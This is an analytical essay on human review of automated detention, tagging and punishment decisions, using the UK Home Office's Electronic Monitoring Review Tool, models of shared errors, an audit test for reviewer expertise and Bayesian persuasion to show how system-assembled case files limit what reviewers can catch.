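# Human Review of Automated Detention, Restriction and Punishment When the System Controls the Evidence

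## What the human reviewer is there to do

Governments use software to help decide whom to arrest, detain, tag, restrict or punish. The software may score a person's risk, match a face, flag a file as suspicious or recommend an outcome, and an official usually then approves or rejects the result. When someone objects, governments tend to point to that official. From 2015 to 2020, for instance, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that the Home Office defended the tool by saying it allocated applications and did not decide them. The Home Office stopped using the tool before a court could hear the challenge, so no judge ruled on that defence.

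The strength of the defence depends on what the official can find out and do. Suppose an immigration authority is detaining a man, and an officer must decide this afternoon whether to confirm his detention. A system has rated him at high risk of absconding and recommended keeping him detained. The officer's file contains the rating, a summary of his history, a note of two missed reporting appointments and a paragraph of draft reasons, all of which came from that system. The missed appointments may belong to another man with the same name, but nothing on her screen would let her discover that, so if she refuses to sign, she cannot say why.

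### The basic terms

A *coercive decision* is a public authority's decision to arrest, detain, tag, restrict or punish someone, the *affected person*. A *determination* is the system's output about that person, whether a score, match, flag, recommendation or finding. The *reviewer* is the official who must approve, change or reject the determination, before or after it takes effect. The *case file* is everything the reviewer sees about the case, including whatever the system selected, summarised or drafted. An *override* is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the determination. *Independent evidence* is information about the case that did not pass through the system under review. For the officer above, that could be a paper attendance sheet from the reporting centre, or the man's own account if she talks to him herself.

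Reviewers can fail by *rubber-stamping*, which means approving determinations without examining them, or through *automation bias*, a subtler failure that researchers first noticed in cockpit crews. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the standard definition of automation bias in 1996. They described it as people's tendency to rely on a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental short cut. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, quote this definition and note that it is still widely used. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more simply as over-reliance on a system, even when other information contradicts it.

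Both versions assume that the person has another source of information. In the experiments that Skitka reports in *Automation*, written for NASA, students had accurate gauges beside the automated aid, and most still followed at least some of its wrong prompts. The detention officer has no such independent source, so she may read the whole file carefully, show no automation bias, and still approve a wrong determination. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help her find the namesake.

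Engineers know this problem from accidents. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The plant's instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water still covered the reactor core. Staff took actions that uncovered the core, which at first glance looked like human error.

### A case from first data to last use

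A case passes through six points, and the detained man's case shows what can go wrong at each. The first is data collection. A person or a matching program attaches another man's missed appointments to his entry. Agencies also collect more data about people whom a system has already flagged. Since 2019 the Home Office has looked for sham marriages with a tool that gives couples who want to marry a green or red rating. According to Palmiotto, a red rating can bring interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days. A determination can therefore generate new data about a person, which officials then use for or against them.

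The system then makes its determination, counting the two appointments and rating the man as high-risk. Kazim and Tomlinson describe how such a fault affects the final decision when the system leaves out a relevant factor, or counts one that is irrelevant or does not exist, and the official who relies on the score fails to correct for it. They add that even a perfectly accurate output can lead to a bad decision if the official focuses on one piece of information and neglects the rest, or uses a score made for one kind of decision to make another.

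The third point is the assembly of the file. Germany's migration authority runs a dialect-recognition program on recordings of asylum seekers. Palmiotto writes that the program's probabilities, for example 60 per cent Levantine Arabic and 20 per cent Gulf Arabic, go into a PDF in the applicant's case file. The next official then finds the program's guess filed as one document among the others.

The reviewer then makes the decision. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a Harm Assessment Risk Tool that rated suspects as low, moderate or high risk for reoffending, and left officers to choose between custody and rehabilitation. The tool is one of the examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed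 the rating, but its source is a press report, which mostly describes a concern that officers might rely on the tool too much.

Fifth, the system records that the officer approved the decision and when, and the draft reasons become her reasons. An approval after an hour of telephone calls may leave the same entry as one after ten seconds.

Finally, somebody uses those entries, either to judge the reviewer or to change the system. A common measure is the *override rate*, the share of determinations that reviewers depart from. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS accepts that such a number may reflect trust in the tool, but doubts how much independent judgement reviewers exercise. People can also behave differently when their superiors watch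 the rate. Between 2014 and 2019, a program in Poland sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

The officer's signature now counts as a second opinion on the detained man's risk, and it will be in the file at his next review. If the authority uses approvals to tune the system, the namesake's appointments will also affect how it identifies high-risk people.

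### Three purposes, and what each one needs

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a law might put a person into an automated process, including slowing it down and saving jobs, and complain that policymakers rarely state which they have in mind. For coercive decisions, three purposes matter most, and their requirements are quite different.

One purpose of human review is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. When they did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong. Even when a human had reviewed the case, Crootof and colleagues report, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed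 in other ways, so the gap does not measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

A reviewer who is there to correct errors must have the power to change the result. She also needs facts that can contradict the determination, which in practice means some independent evidence and the time to get it. Without such facts, she can reject the determination but has no reason to.

The reviewer is also there to exercise discretion, or mercy. Suppose the appointments were the detained man's, and he missed them because his daughter was in hospital. The system made no factual error. Crootof and colleagues call the human task here situational correction, and compare it to equity, the old legal idea that a general rule sometimes gives the wrong answer in a particular case. Judges do this when they depart from sentencing guidelines that leave out mitigating circumstances. The reviewer needs to know things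 the database may not record, and the surest way to learn them is to hear the person. She also needs permission to decide against a determination that is *correct on its own terms*. Such a decision is harder to defend to a superior than correcting an error, because she has no mistake to point to. One objection is that case-by-case mercy treats similar people differently, and Crootof and colleagues concede that if tailoring becomes the default, the system loses its benefits of consistency and speed.

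The last purpose is to make someone answerable. Crootof and colleagues argue that it may be legitimate to hold the reviewer responsible for the final decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. But an organisation can also assign responsibility to a person who has none of these. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", describes an operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it.

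After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. Neither helmsman had realised that the wrong station was steering, because the notice showing which one had control was too small. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail in ways that are often outside the human's control, and warns against using the law to scapegoat that person.

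A signature serves this purpose but can fail the other two. It attaches a name and a date to a decision, so that a court, a minister or an employer knows whom to hold responsible. But an official needs neither information nor real power to sign. An authority can therefore truthfully state that a named official took every detention decision in a given month, even if nobody checked an appointment or heard about a sick daughter.

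A more demanding form of answerability requires the official to explain the decision to the person it affects. A prisoner needs reasons so that he can contest them or accept them. To give them, Crootof and colleagues say, the reviewer needs insight into how the machine reached its result, though not necessarily the ability to change it; without that insight, her explanation is an after-the-fact rationalisation. Giving the officer draft reasons makes this worse, because the detainee then receives an explanation that she never worked out herself.

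### Review before the decision takes effect, and review on complaint

The officer in the example carries out a *prior review*, before the confirmation takes effect. Prior review covers every case that reaches it, and the affected person does not have to do anything to get it. The EDPS considers this stage critical because an operator can still intervene before the output does harm. Palmiotto reports that EU judges take a similar view of the automated screening of travel and communications data, requiring an individual, non-automated re-examination of a positive result before any measure is taken against the person.

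*Later review* happens when someone complains or appeals, or when an auditor samples the case. Its one advantage is that the affected person can bring evidence that the system never handled. The detained man, for example, knows better than anyone which appointments he missed. But he has to know that the appointments are the reason, and get his evidence out of a detention centre. In Michigan, the system treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds to proceed. Sampling does not depend on the person taking action, but the EDPS points out that it finds errors only after the harm is done and may not help people whose cases are not sampled.

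Delay does more harm in detention than almost anywhere else. Michigan eventually reversed some 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million. A late refund still gives back what the state took, but nobody can give back three weeks spent in a cell. A detained person may also lose the job or home that would have counted in his favour at the next assessment.

Prior review does not fully solve this, because it comes before only the decision being reviewed. A review of whether to continue detention, for example, comes after the arrest. The EDPS gives the example of suspects whom a system selects for arrest and search and whom officers release after a proper check. Careful review also takes time, which a detained person spends locked up, so it matters a lot what happens if no one decides. If detention continues until an official ends it, every day of inaction carries out the system's recommendation.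 If it lapses unless an official confirms it, delay helps the detainee, and the officer is under pressure to sign quickly.

### Authority, or better decisions

The EDPS counts oversight as meaningful only when a person takes an active part and the system's decisions are better for it, so a purely formal or symbolic check is not enough. It calls this a working definition and says it is not a legal interpretation. Other definitions concern the reviewer's position. In a note to the same paper, the EDPS describes the operator as properly trained and having enough authority to override the system. Under EU guidelines on automated decisions, as Palmiotto reports them, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to influence the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

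The officer with the namesake's file has the rank, the training and a reject button, so she passes a test of authority alone. She fails the improvement test, at least in this case, because the man would have stayed in detention with or without her. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices from 2016 to 2019, is a real example of this gap between authority and improvement. The EDPS writes that staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the notices, but management set targets for volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

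Whether reviewers improve decisions is a better test than whether they have authority, but it is much harder to apply. An inspector can confirm authority from a job description, but confirming improvement requires knowing which determinations were wrong, and that may not be clear from the system's own records. Agreement between reviewer and system is a poor measure because a reviewer who approves everything agrees every time, and counting overrides would reward reviewers for overriding at random. Merciful releases are also hard to assess, because no fact settles whether they were correct. The EDPS says that reviewers in such cases need guidance on what a good decision looks like. Even a process that improves decisions on average may not help a particular detainee.

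A workable definition for coercive decisions is that review is *meaningful* when the reviewer has the authority, time, competence and information to change the outcome, and does change it when the determination is wrong. An agency can provide authority through a written instruction, time by hiring more officers, and competence through training. Information is the hardest to provide because, as long as the system assembles the case file, the agency has to build a separate way for facts to reach the reviewer.

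## How the system assembles the file the reviewer reads

The detention officer could not find the namesake because everything she was shown came from one system. Software can shape a case file at several stages, keeping a different kind of fact from the reviewer at each one.

The system first selects which cases the reviewer sees. Some surveillance towers on the US border pick out the movements that an agent looks at, and a Home Office tool called IPIC recommends immigration cases for staff to act on. A reviewer who sees only the selected cases cannot compare them with the rest. For example, if everyone on an officer's list has missed two appointments, she has no way to learn whether most people who miss two attend the third.

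Software may also select which sources to search for the file. An attendance database can show that a man missed an appointment, but the letter explaining that his daughter was in hospital may be in an inbox that the software doesn't search. The officer then sees an empty field, which looks the same whether no letter exists or nobody looked for one.

When software turns records into a score, the officer loses details that she could have checked. She can call the reporting centre to check an appointment on 3 May, but she cannot check a risk score of 72 that way. A summary keeps more of the detail, although she still cannot see what it leaves out.

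The options on the screen and the draft reasons come after the facts, but they can also affect the decision. An officer whose screen offers only "detain" and "release with a tag" has to think of plain release herself and write her own reasons for it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains migrants, once removed the recommendation to release from its detention software.

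### The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool

A British tool for reviewing GPS tags combined most of these methods. The Home Office must electronically tag people on immigration bail who face deportation, usually after a criminal conviction, unless tagging would breach their human rights or be impractical. It must also review each tag regularly. From 2022 its caseworkers did this with the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), which recommended either keeping a person on an ankle tag or moving them to a "non-fitted device", a handheld tracker that records the person's location around the clock and requires a fingerprint several times a day.

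Most of what outsiders know about the tool's screens comes from Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint the London campaign group made in August 2025 to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The group worked from training papers that the Home Office released under freedom of information law with many passages blacked out. Privacy International opposes the GPS tagging of migrants, and its evidence includes no direct observation of caseworkers. Its description of the screens deserves more confidence than its conclusions about how carefully staff used them, because the description follows the Home Office's own papers.

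### One review, screen by screen

Tomas, an invented example, received a six-year sentence for conspiracy to defraud and has worn an ankle tag for thirteen months. His charger is faulty, so the tag has gone flat several times in the past three months. He also sleeps badly because of the tag and has told his doctor, but not the Home Office.

Before she opens the form, Tomas's caseworker collects facts in a Word document. She notes when the tag last made contact, any battery failures or signs of tampering with the strap, and whether he has reported to the authorities as required. She also needs his offences, his vulnerabilities and any barriers to removing him from the country, and following the training papers, she looks for these in his past detention reviews. She does this part by hand, but much of what she gathers is what the Home Office has already concluded about him.

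She then enters his identification number, and the form fills in his name, his gender, and the nature and length of his sentence. It also fills in who granted him bail and whether he has extra conditions such as a curfew. Her job is to check that these entries are correct.

The form next gives Tomas's risk of harm, using a score that the software calculates from his offending. The Home Office's staff guidance, *Immigration bail (accessible)* (2025), sorts offences into four categories of harm, from low to very high. The categories overlap. Conspiracy to defraud appears under medium harm and also under high harm, in an entry that covers conspiracy to murder. Perjury is listed under both low and medium harm. One high-harm entry, "Somali Region Programme", does not name an offence. Neither the guidance nor the training papers explain how a category becomes a number, and Privacy International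 found no step at which a caseworker could change the score.

Suppose the software gives Tomas 420, which puts him in tier 2. The Home Office's table shows how long it expects people in each tier to spend on each device.

| Tier | Harm score | Sentence | Months on ankle tag | Months on handheld device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 or more | 15 years | 24 | Indefinite |
| 2 | 400 to 599 | 6 years | 12 | 30 |
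| 3 | 250 to 399 | 4 years | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 150 to 249 | 3 years | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | Below 150 | Under 3 years | 4 | 16 |

Tomas can therefore expect at least 42 months of tracking. Under the table, a score of 399 would have meant a minimum of 32 months, so a single point can add ten months.

It is unclear how firmly these periods bind the caseworker. In its guidance, the Home Office calls them "purely indicative" and says they may vary with a person's behaviour and the supply of devices. It also allows them to end earlier on human rights grounds. According to Privacy International, however, the training papers rule out a move to the handheld device before the minimum period has passed, and the caseworker's task is to confirm that it has. If she had reviewed Tomas in his ninth month, she would probably have treated the twelve months as a rule.

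On the vulnerability screen, she answers yes or no to whether Tomas has health problems, safeguarding concerns or official recognition as a trafficking victim. If she answers yes, she chooses from a short list: the vulnerability has no evidence behind it, there is evidence but he can still comply with monitoring, or it justifies a change of device. The list has no option to say that the tracking should stop. The doctor's note about Tomas's sleep is not in the Home Office's records, so even if he mentions the problem, she is likely to choose "unevidenced". With the note on file, and confirmation that a sufficiently senior official had made the request, she could have chosen a change of device, and the tool would have skipped the questions about his compliance.

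The flat batteries count against him in those questions. The caseworker enters battery failures, strap tampering, new convictions, missed reporting appointments and any period when the tag was out of contact. Much of this evidence comes from the tag, which sends its data to the company that runs the monitoring. The company notifies the Home Office of breaches, and the Home Office has to request the underlying data if it wants to look further. Each tier has its own limit for battery and reporting breaches over three months, but the Home Office has blacked out the numbers. In any tier, more than seven days out of contact counts as non-compliance unless the wearer has an acceptable explanation.

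A battery that goes flat because of a faulty charger may produce the same entry as one the wearer neglected to charge. As a safeguard, the guidance requires the Home Office to invite the wearer to explain when a breach prompts a review, and normally to allow ten days for a reply. On a scheduled review, the caseworker will see Tomas's explanation only if someone has already asked him for it and his answer has reached her file. Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* reports that tags in the group's own experiment sometimes placed the wearer on the wrong street. That is a reason to doubt location records, but it does not show how often chargers fail, which is what matters for Tomas.

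On the first of the two remaining screens, the caseworker records that his removal is not imminent, because he has no travel document. On the second, she considers whether any "other risks" are serious enough to justify continued monitoring. If none of the listed risks applies but she still wants to monitor him, she can select "other". Privacy International describes no equivalent choice for a caseworker who wants monitoring to end.

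Suppose the flat batteries exceed the limit for tier 2, so the tool produces a red result, meaning Tomas should stay on the ankle tag, and the caseworker accepts it. Three months later he has a working charger and a clean record, so the result is green and he moves to the handheld device. If he then spends the expected 30 months on that device, the Home Office will have tracked him for 46 months instead of 42, with most of the difference caused by a faulty charger.

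### The missing option

The tool could not have recommended at either review that the Home Office stop tracking Tomas. The training papers show only the red and green results, but the Home Office's guidance lists "no device" among the possible recommendations. The guidance may describe a version that the Home Office was still planning, because officials told the Public Law Project, a legal charity, that they intended eventually to move the EMRT's work into IPIC.

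The Home Office can reasonably answer the complaint that its software made the choice. It tells staff that the law requires a person to decide, that they may use the recommendation as a starting point, and that they may carry out a review without the tool. They must also consider whether monitoring is still needed. A caseworker who thought Tomas should no longer be tracked could have rejected the recommendation and said so.

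Ending monitoring would have taken her more work, though. Privacy International found prepared forms for keeping someone on either device and for moving them from the ankle tag to the handheld one, but none for this. She would have had to write her own reasons and get a more senior official to agree, because the January edition of the Home Office's guidance (2025) reserved decisions to end monitoring for senior executive officers or above. Quality checks also seem to have favoured keeping people on the ankle tag. An authorising officer had to approve a move to the handheld device and could send the decision back, but the papers mention only a report with feedback for a decision to keep the tag.

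Some of this friction may be deliberate, because Parliament made tagging the default for people facing deportation. But Parliament also made exceptions, and a review is supposed to identify who qualifies for them. Privacy International argues that the High Court, in *ADL and Others*, treated these regular reviews as the way the Home Office meets its duty not to tag people unlawfully. On that reading, a form without an option to end monitoring omits the review's most important question.

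The figures are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every case, it carried out 1,768 reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9 per cent of them, or about sixteen. The legal default might have kept the rate just as low without the tool. Separating the tool's effect from the default's would require the rate for similar people whom caseworkers reviewed by hand.

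### Reasons that exist before the decision

When the caseworker moves Tomas to the handheld device, the software also supplies her reasons. The standard text refers to his offending history and continues: "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned to an NFD" (non-fitted device). According to the training papers, she should add the text herself if the software fails to produce it.

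"Proportionate" is a legal conclusion, and to reach it properly she has to weigh what the tracking achieves against what it does to Tomas. She may well have done so, but the wording would be the same if she had only checked his name and clicked "accept". It also gives offending history as the main consideration, whatever she found most important.

Standard wording reminds staff of the legal test and stops them from leaving out something the law requires. A form could keep those benefits and still leave a blank space for staff to explain why this person needs this device on today's facts. The EMRT's form did have a comments box, but the training papers suggest that it was for information the tool had not filled in, such as barriers to removal.

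### Whether the tool is still in use

The Home Office acknowledges using the EMRT from 7 November 2022 until August 2023. It says it stopped because there was too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient. In April 2024 it told the law firm Duncan Lewis that staff were carrying out reviews manually, and in September 2024 it said it was not using any alternative tool.

Privacy International disputes this, citing a letter that the Home Office sent to another firm, Wilson Solicitors, in May 2024. In it, the Home Office said that officials had entered a client's details into a "support tool" during a scheduled review. The letter describes the tool in the present tense, but the date of the review is blacked out in the public copy of the complaint. If the review took place before August 2023, the letter is consistent with the Home Office's account. The June 2025 edition of the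 staff guidance still told decision-makers that they "may have access" to such a tool, which could mean that it was still in use, that a replacement was planned, or that the passage was out of date.

The regulator has not settled the matter either. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was investigating the complaint, but printed no reply from the Home Office, which the magazine had approached for comment. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no decision at the end of May 2026. An earlier ruling on tagging is easy to confuse with this complaint. The ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice over a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 people who had arrived by unauthorised routes. It found that the Home Office had not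 properly assessed the pilot's privacy risks, but did not rule on the EMRT.

### When a language model writes the summary

The EMRT inserted fixed sentences. A language model can write the text itself, which makes a file easier to read and its mistakes harder to notice. The Home Office has tested AI summaries of asylum interviews, and police officers can now use similar software to draft their reports.

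An asylum seeker might say early in a long interview that soldiers came to her house in March, then correct this to May an hour later because the interpreter had converted the date from another calendar wrongly. A summary might describe her dates as inconsistent, which is literally true but could destroy her credibility. Another might give only the May date, so the official never learns about the interpreting problem. A test that counted only false statements would pass both summaries. Any error rate for such a tool therefore needs an explanation of what the testers counted, including whether they looked for omissions.

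Omissions are also harder to find than false statements. If the summary contains a false statement and a page reference, the official can turn to that page and correct it. But to find an omission she has to read the whole transcript, and then the summary has saved her no time. An agency that introduces summaries to save reading time therefore accepts that officials will miss some omissions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many there are and how much they matter. Even a low rate may be too high when a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

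Police reports raise a further problem because the officer who signs the report also witnessed the event. Suppose software drafts a report from an officer's body camera audio. The recording contains a man saying "I'm not resisting", but the officer saw him pull his arm away. The officer should add this, since the audio could not have captured it. He may also leave in a fluent sentence that describes something he did not see, and come to remember the event that way.

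If the police force keeps only the signed report and not the software's first draft, a defence lawyer cannot tell which sentences the officer wrote and which he left in place. With both versions, she can ask him about each change. But comparing them won't show whether he left the draft unchanged because he found it accurate or because he never read it, or whether a sentence he added is an honest memory or an invention. The force would also have to keep the recording, so that she could check both versions against something that neither the software nor the officer wrote.

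### The affected person's own account

Tomas could have told the caseworker about the charger before the first review, but he would have needed to know that it mattered. Privacy International found that tag wearers received no information about the harm score, and that the Home Office told them in a January 2023 notice, when the tool was in use, that reviews involved no automated decision-making. The Home Office also keeps its limits on battery failures secret, which makes them difficult to contest.

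He could write to the Home Office asking it to end the monitoring. A separate legal team would then consider his request without using the tool, and would address the question missing from the scheduled review. That route favours people with lawyers. Privacy International cites an estimate that 57 per cent of people claiming asylum had no legal aid representative in November 2024, although asylum seekers and tag wearers are groups that only partly overlap.

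Even when an affected person speaks up, the reviewer may be reading a machine's version of what they said. In June 2026 ICE relaxed its standards for the contractors and jails that hold its roughly 60,000 detainees. The Texas broadcaster KSAT reports that facilities may now use machine translation or generative AI for "noncritical communication", which can include exchanging information with detainees when they arrive, talking to them in their housing units and responding to their grievances.

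ICE said that it revised the standards to reduce the burden on detention operators, and that detainees will still get free interpretation and translation. A guard who shares no language with a detainee may understand more through a phone translation app than through gestures, and an occasional mistake does little harm when the question is about laundry. But Homer Venters, an expert on health care in detention, told KSAT that grievances often contain urgent information, such as a patient's report that staff have denied him lifesaving care. He also said that the changes could reduce access to human interpreters, because ICE had removed requirements for interpretation in person and by telephone, and that the rule left it unclear whether facilities could use AI for health assessments.

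Someone has to understand a message before they can know whether it is critical. If a detainee writes that he has not had his heart tablets for three days, and the software translates this as a request for tablets, the person sorting grievances may put it in the wrong pile. The same could happen to a complaint that the missed appointments in a detainee's file belong to somebody else, because an official who cannot read his language depends on the translation. If the facility keeps only the English version, a human interpreter cannot go back to the original words later, and the mistake stays in the file as the detainee's own account.

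## Which errors a reviewer can detect from the system's own evidence

The detention officer can detect only the errors that leave some trace in her file, however carefully she reads and even if she shows no automation bias. The value of her review therefore depends on how many of the system's errors leave a trace there.

### Errors that are also in the file

A hypothetical system recommends detention in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 1,000. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors visible to her and never rejects a correct recommendation. If every error is visible, she catches 600 and leaves 400 people wrongly detained.

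Now suppose that 80 per cent of the 1,000 errors are *shared errors*, meaning the same mistake is in both the determination and the file she uses to check it, as with the namesake's missed appointments. She can then see only the other 200, and she catches 120 of them.

| | Every error visible | 80 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she could see | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors she catches | 600 | 120 |
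| Wrong detentions that remain | 400 | 880 |
| Share of confirmed detentions that are wrong | 4.3% | 8.9% |

Without review, 10 per cent of the detentions would be wrong. The reviewer's approval adds a good deal of assurance that a detention is correct if the evidence reveals every error, but very little if the evidence repeats most of the errors, even though she works equally hard in both cases.

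In general, if there are W wrong determinations, a share s of them are shared errors, and the reviewer catches a share c of the rest, then W × (1 − c(1 − s)) wrong determinations remain. Training that raised her catch rate from 60 to 90 per cent would reduce the number remaining only from 880 to 820, and perfect attention would reduce it to 800. Halving the share of shared errors would reduce it to 640, even if her catch rate stayed at 60 per cent. If she rejected some of the remaining files at random, she would reject about ten correct determinations for every wrong one.

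These figures are illustrative, and the proportion of shared errors will vary between systems. A reviewer can see when a program has applied the wrong rule to accurate records, but she usually can't see when it has attached records to the wrong person. The exception is when the file contradicts itself, for example by showing that the man signed in at another reporting centre on the morning he supposedly failed to report.

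### The most that a file can reveal

There is also a limit on how good her decisions can be when the file is all she has. Call the system's inputs on a case X, and the fact that matters, such as whether the man would abscond, Y. If software computes the file from those inputs, the file is some function g(X). The officer applies a decision rule d to the file, so her decision is d(g(X)). Let L be the cost of a decision given the truth, and E the average over all cases. Then

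E[L(d(g(X)), Y)] ≥ min over r of E[L(r(X), Y)],

where r stands for any possible rule for deciding from X. The proof takes one step. "Produce the file, then decide as the officer would" is itself a rule for deciding from X, so the best rule of that kind must do at least as well as she does. In words, she cannot do better on average than the best possible use of the system's inputs.

A reviewer who has only the system's evidence can still do better than the system, because real systems often use their inputs badly. Suppose a system recommends detaining 100 men who missed two appointments, and 40 of them would abscond. The system is wrong about the other 60. Its records also show that 50 of the men came in the next morning to apologise. Only 5 of those 50 would abscond, compared with 35 of the other 50. A reviewer who notices the apologies in the files and releases the men who came in makes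 20 mistakes instead of 60, because she releases 5 who abscond and detains 15 who would not have.

If both kinds of mistake count equally, nobody could make fewer than 20 using those facts alone. To do better, the officer would have to learn something about the individual men, such as why each missed his appointments. Her experience of how people behave can't lower that minimum, because the best possible rule already makes full use of the connection between those facts and absconding. But her experience may well help her get closer to the minimum than the software does.

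### Testing whether reviewers add information

A reviewer may improve on a system by using its inputs better or by bringing in new information. An agency can't learn which she is doing by comparing her accuracy with the system's. If it relies on that comparison, it may also overlook a reviewer who has valuable information but uses it poorly.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether an expert's decision Ŷ adds information about an outcome Y beyond what the inputs X provide. The starting hypothesis is that it adds no information, written Y ⊥ Ŷ | X. This hypothesis always holds for an officer who sees only a file computed from X, however clever she is.

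To test whether an expert uses information outside the inputs, the researchers find pairs of cases with the same inputs and swap the expert's two decisions at random. Suppose a doctor admits one of two patients with identical records and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to need hospital care. If the doctor was guessing, swapping her decisions is as likely to improve her accuracy as to worsen it. The researchers repeat the random swaps many times across all the pairs. If her real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, she was probably using something outside the inputs.

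They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had to admit or discharge. The inputs were the nine patient characteristics used to calculate a standard risk score. Doctors admitted 86 per cent of the patients and were right in 55 per cent of cases. Admitting only patients who scored above 2 would have been right in 66 per cent of cases, but would have sent home 3 per cent of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 1 per cent.

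The doctors evidently had relevant information that the score left out, although they looked replaceable on accuracy alone. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made their record worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. Guesswork would have produced about 22 of each. The test doesn't identify the missing information, but Alur and colleagues give the example of blood-thinning medication, which a doctor can ask about and the score ignores.

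An immigration authority would find the test harder to run, because the decision to detain affects the outcome. A man in detention cannot abscond, so nobody learns whether he would have. Alur and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The problem was smaller in the hospital data, because other specialists usually decided on treatment after admission and the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. An authority could instead test reviewers on facts that someone can establish later, such as whether the missed appointments belonged to the detainee.

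If X is only the risk score, a positive result might mean just that officers read the rest of the file. To show that officers found something outside the file, the authority would have to match whole files, and two files with pages of free text are almost never identical. A negative result is also weak evidence when there are few pairs. With only 100 pairs, even the result for the emergency doctors narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test also cannot assess merciful releases.

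### Persuasion with true evidence

The faults discussed so far were accidental. Someone can also push a reviewer towards one outcome by choosing what goes in the file, even if every statement in it is true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much influence this selection can have.

In their example, a judge must convict or acquit, and everyone knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results.

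With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can do better than either by designing a test that always comes out "guilty" for the guilty, and also comes out "guilty" for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" result. The judge sees that a defendant with this result is exactly 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60. (If ties worry the prosecutor, he can make the test slightly more accurate and settle for 58 or 59.)

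The judge reasons correctly, nobody lies to her, and she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the test. She gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, the 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions. She would have got the same number right by ignoring the investigation and acquitting everyone, so the prosecutor's evidence has not made her more accurate. It has, however, given him twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would have.

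The prosecutor cannot get more than 60 per cent of defendants convicted. If the judge convicts a fraction q of defendants, and those she convicts are guilty with probability t or more, then the guilty people she convicts make up at least q × t of all defendants. Only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, so q can be at most 0.3 ÷ t, which is 60 per cent when t is 0.5. A higher standard of proof raises t and so lowers this limit.

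| Standard of proof | Convicted, per 100 defendants | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |

When conviction requires a 90 per cent probability of guilt, the prosecutor gets one third of defendants convicted, hardly more than the share who are guilty. All the guilty are still convicted in this example because the prosecutor can make his test as accurate as he needs to. The evidence available to predict absconding may never show that anyone is 90 per cent likely to abscond, and the same standard would then release everyone.

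A detention file could work like the prosecutor's test. Suppose 30 of 100 men would abscond, and all 30 have missed appointments. Another 30, who would not abscond, also missed appointments because they were in hospital or at work, and they wrote to explain. The authority's software searches the attendance records but not the inbox, so the officer receives 60 accurate reports of missed appointments. Half of these men would abscond, so if she detains anyone with at least an even chance of absconding, she detains all 60.

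### How closely a detention system fits the model

Kamenica and Gentzkow do not discuss detention software, so the comparison depends on whether its circumstances resemble the prosecutor's. One of their assumptions is that the prosecutor has to choose his investigation in advance and cannot hide a result he dislikes. They defend this by citing the US rule that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and organisations that fix a procedure beforehand, such as an agency that chooses how to score hospitals. The assumption suits software unusually well, because a program that runs the same searches in every case also follows a procedure fixed beforehand.

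The judge also knows how the prosecutor designed the test. Many detention systems probably differ from the model here, because an officer may have no idea which databases the software searched. A high standard of proof protects people only if the reviewer knows how weak the evidence is. If the officer wrongly believes that the software checked the inbox, she will take the absence of a letter to mean that the man had no excuse, and may regard him as almost certain to abscond. She would then detain all 60 men even under a 90 per cent standard.

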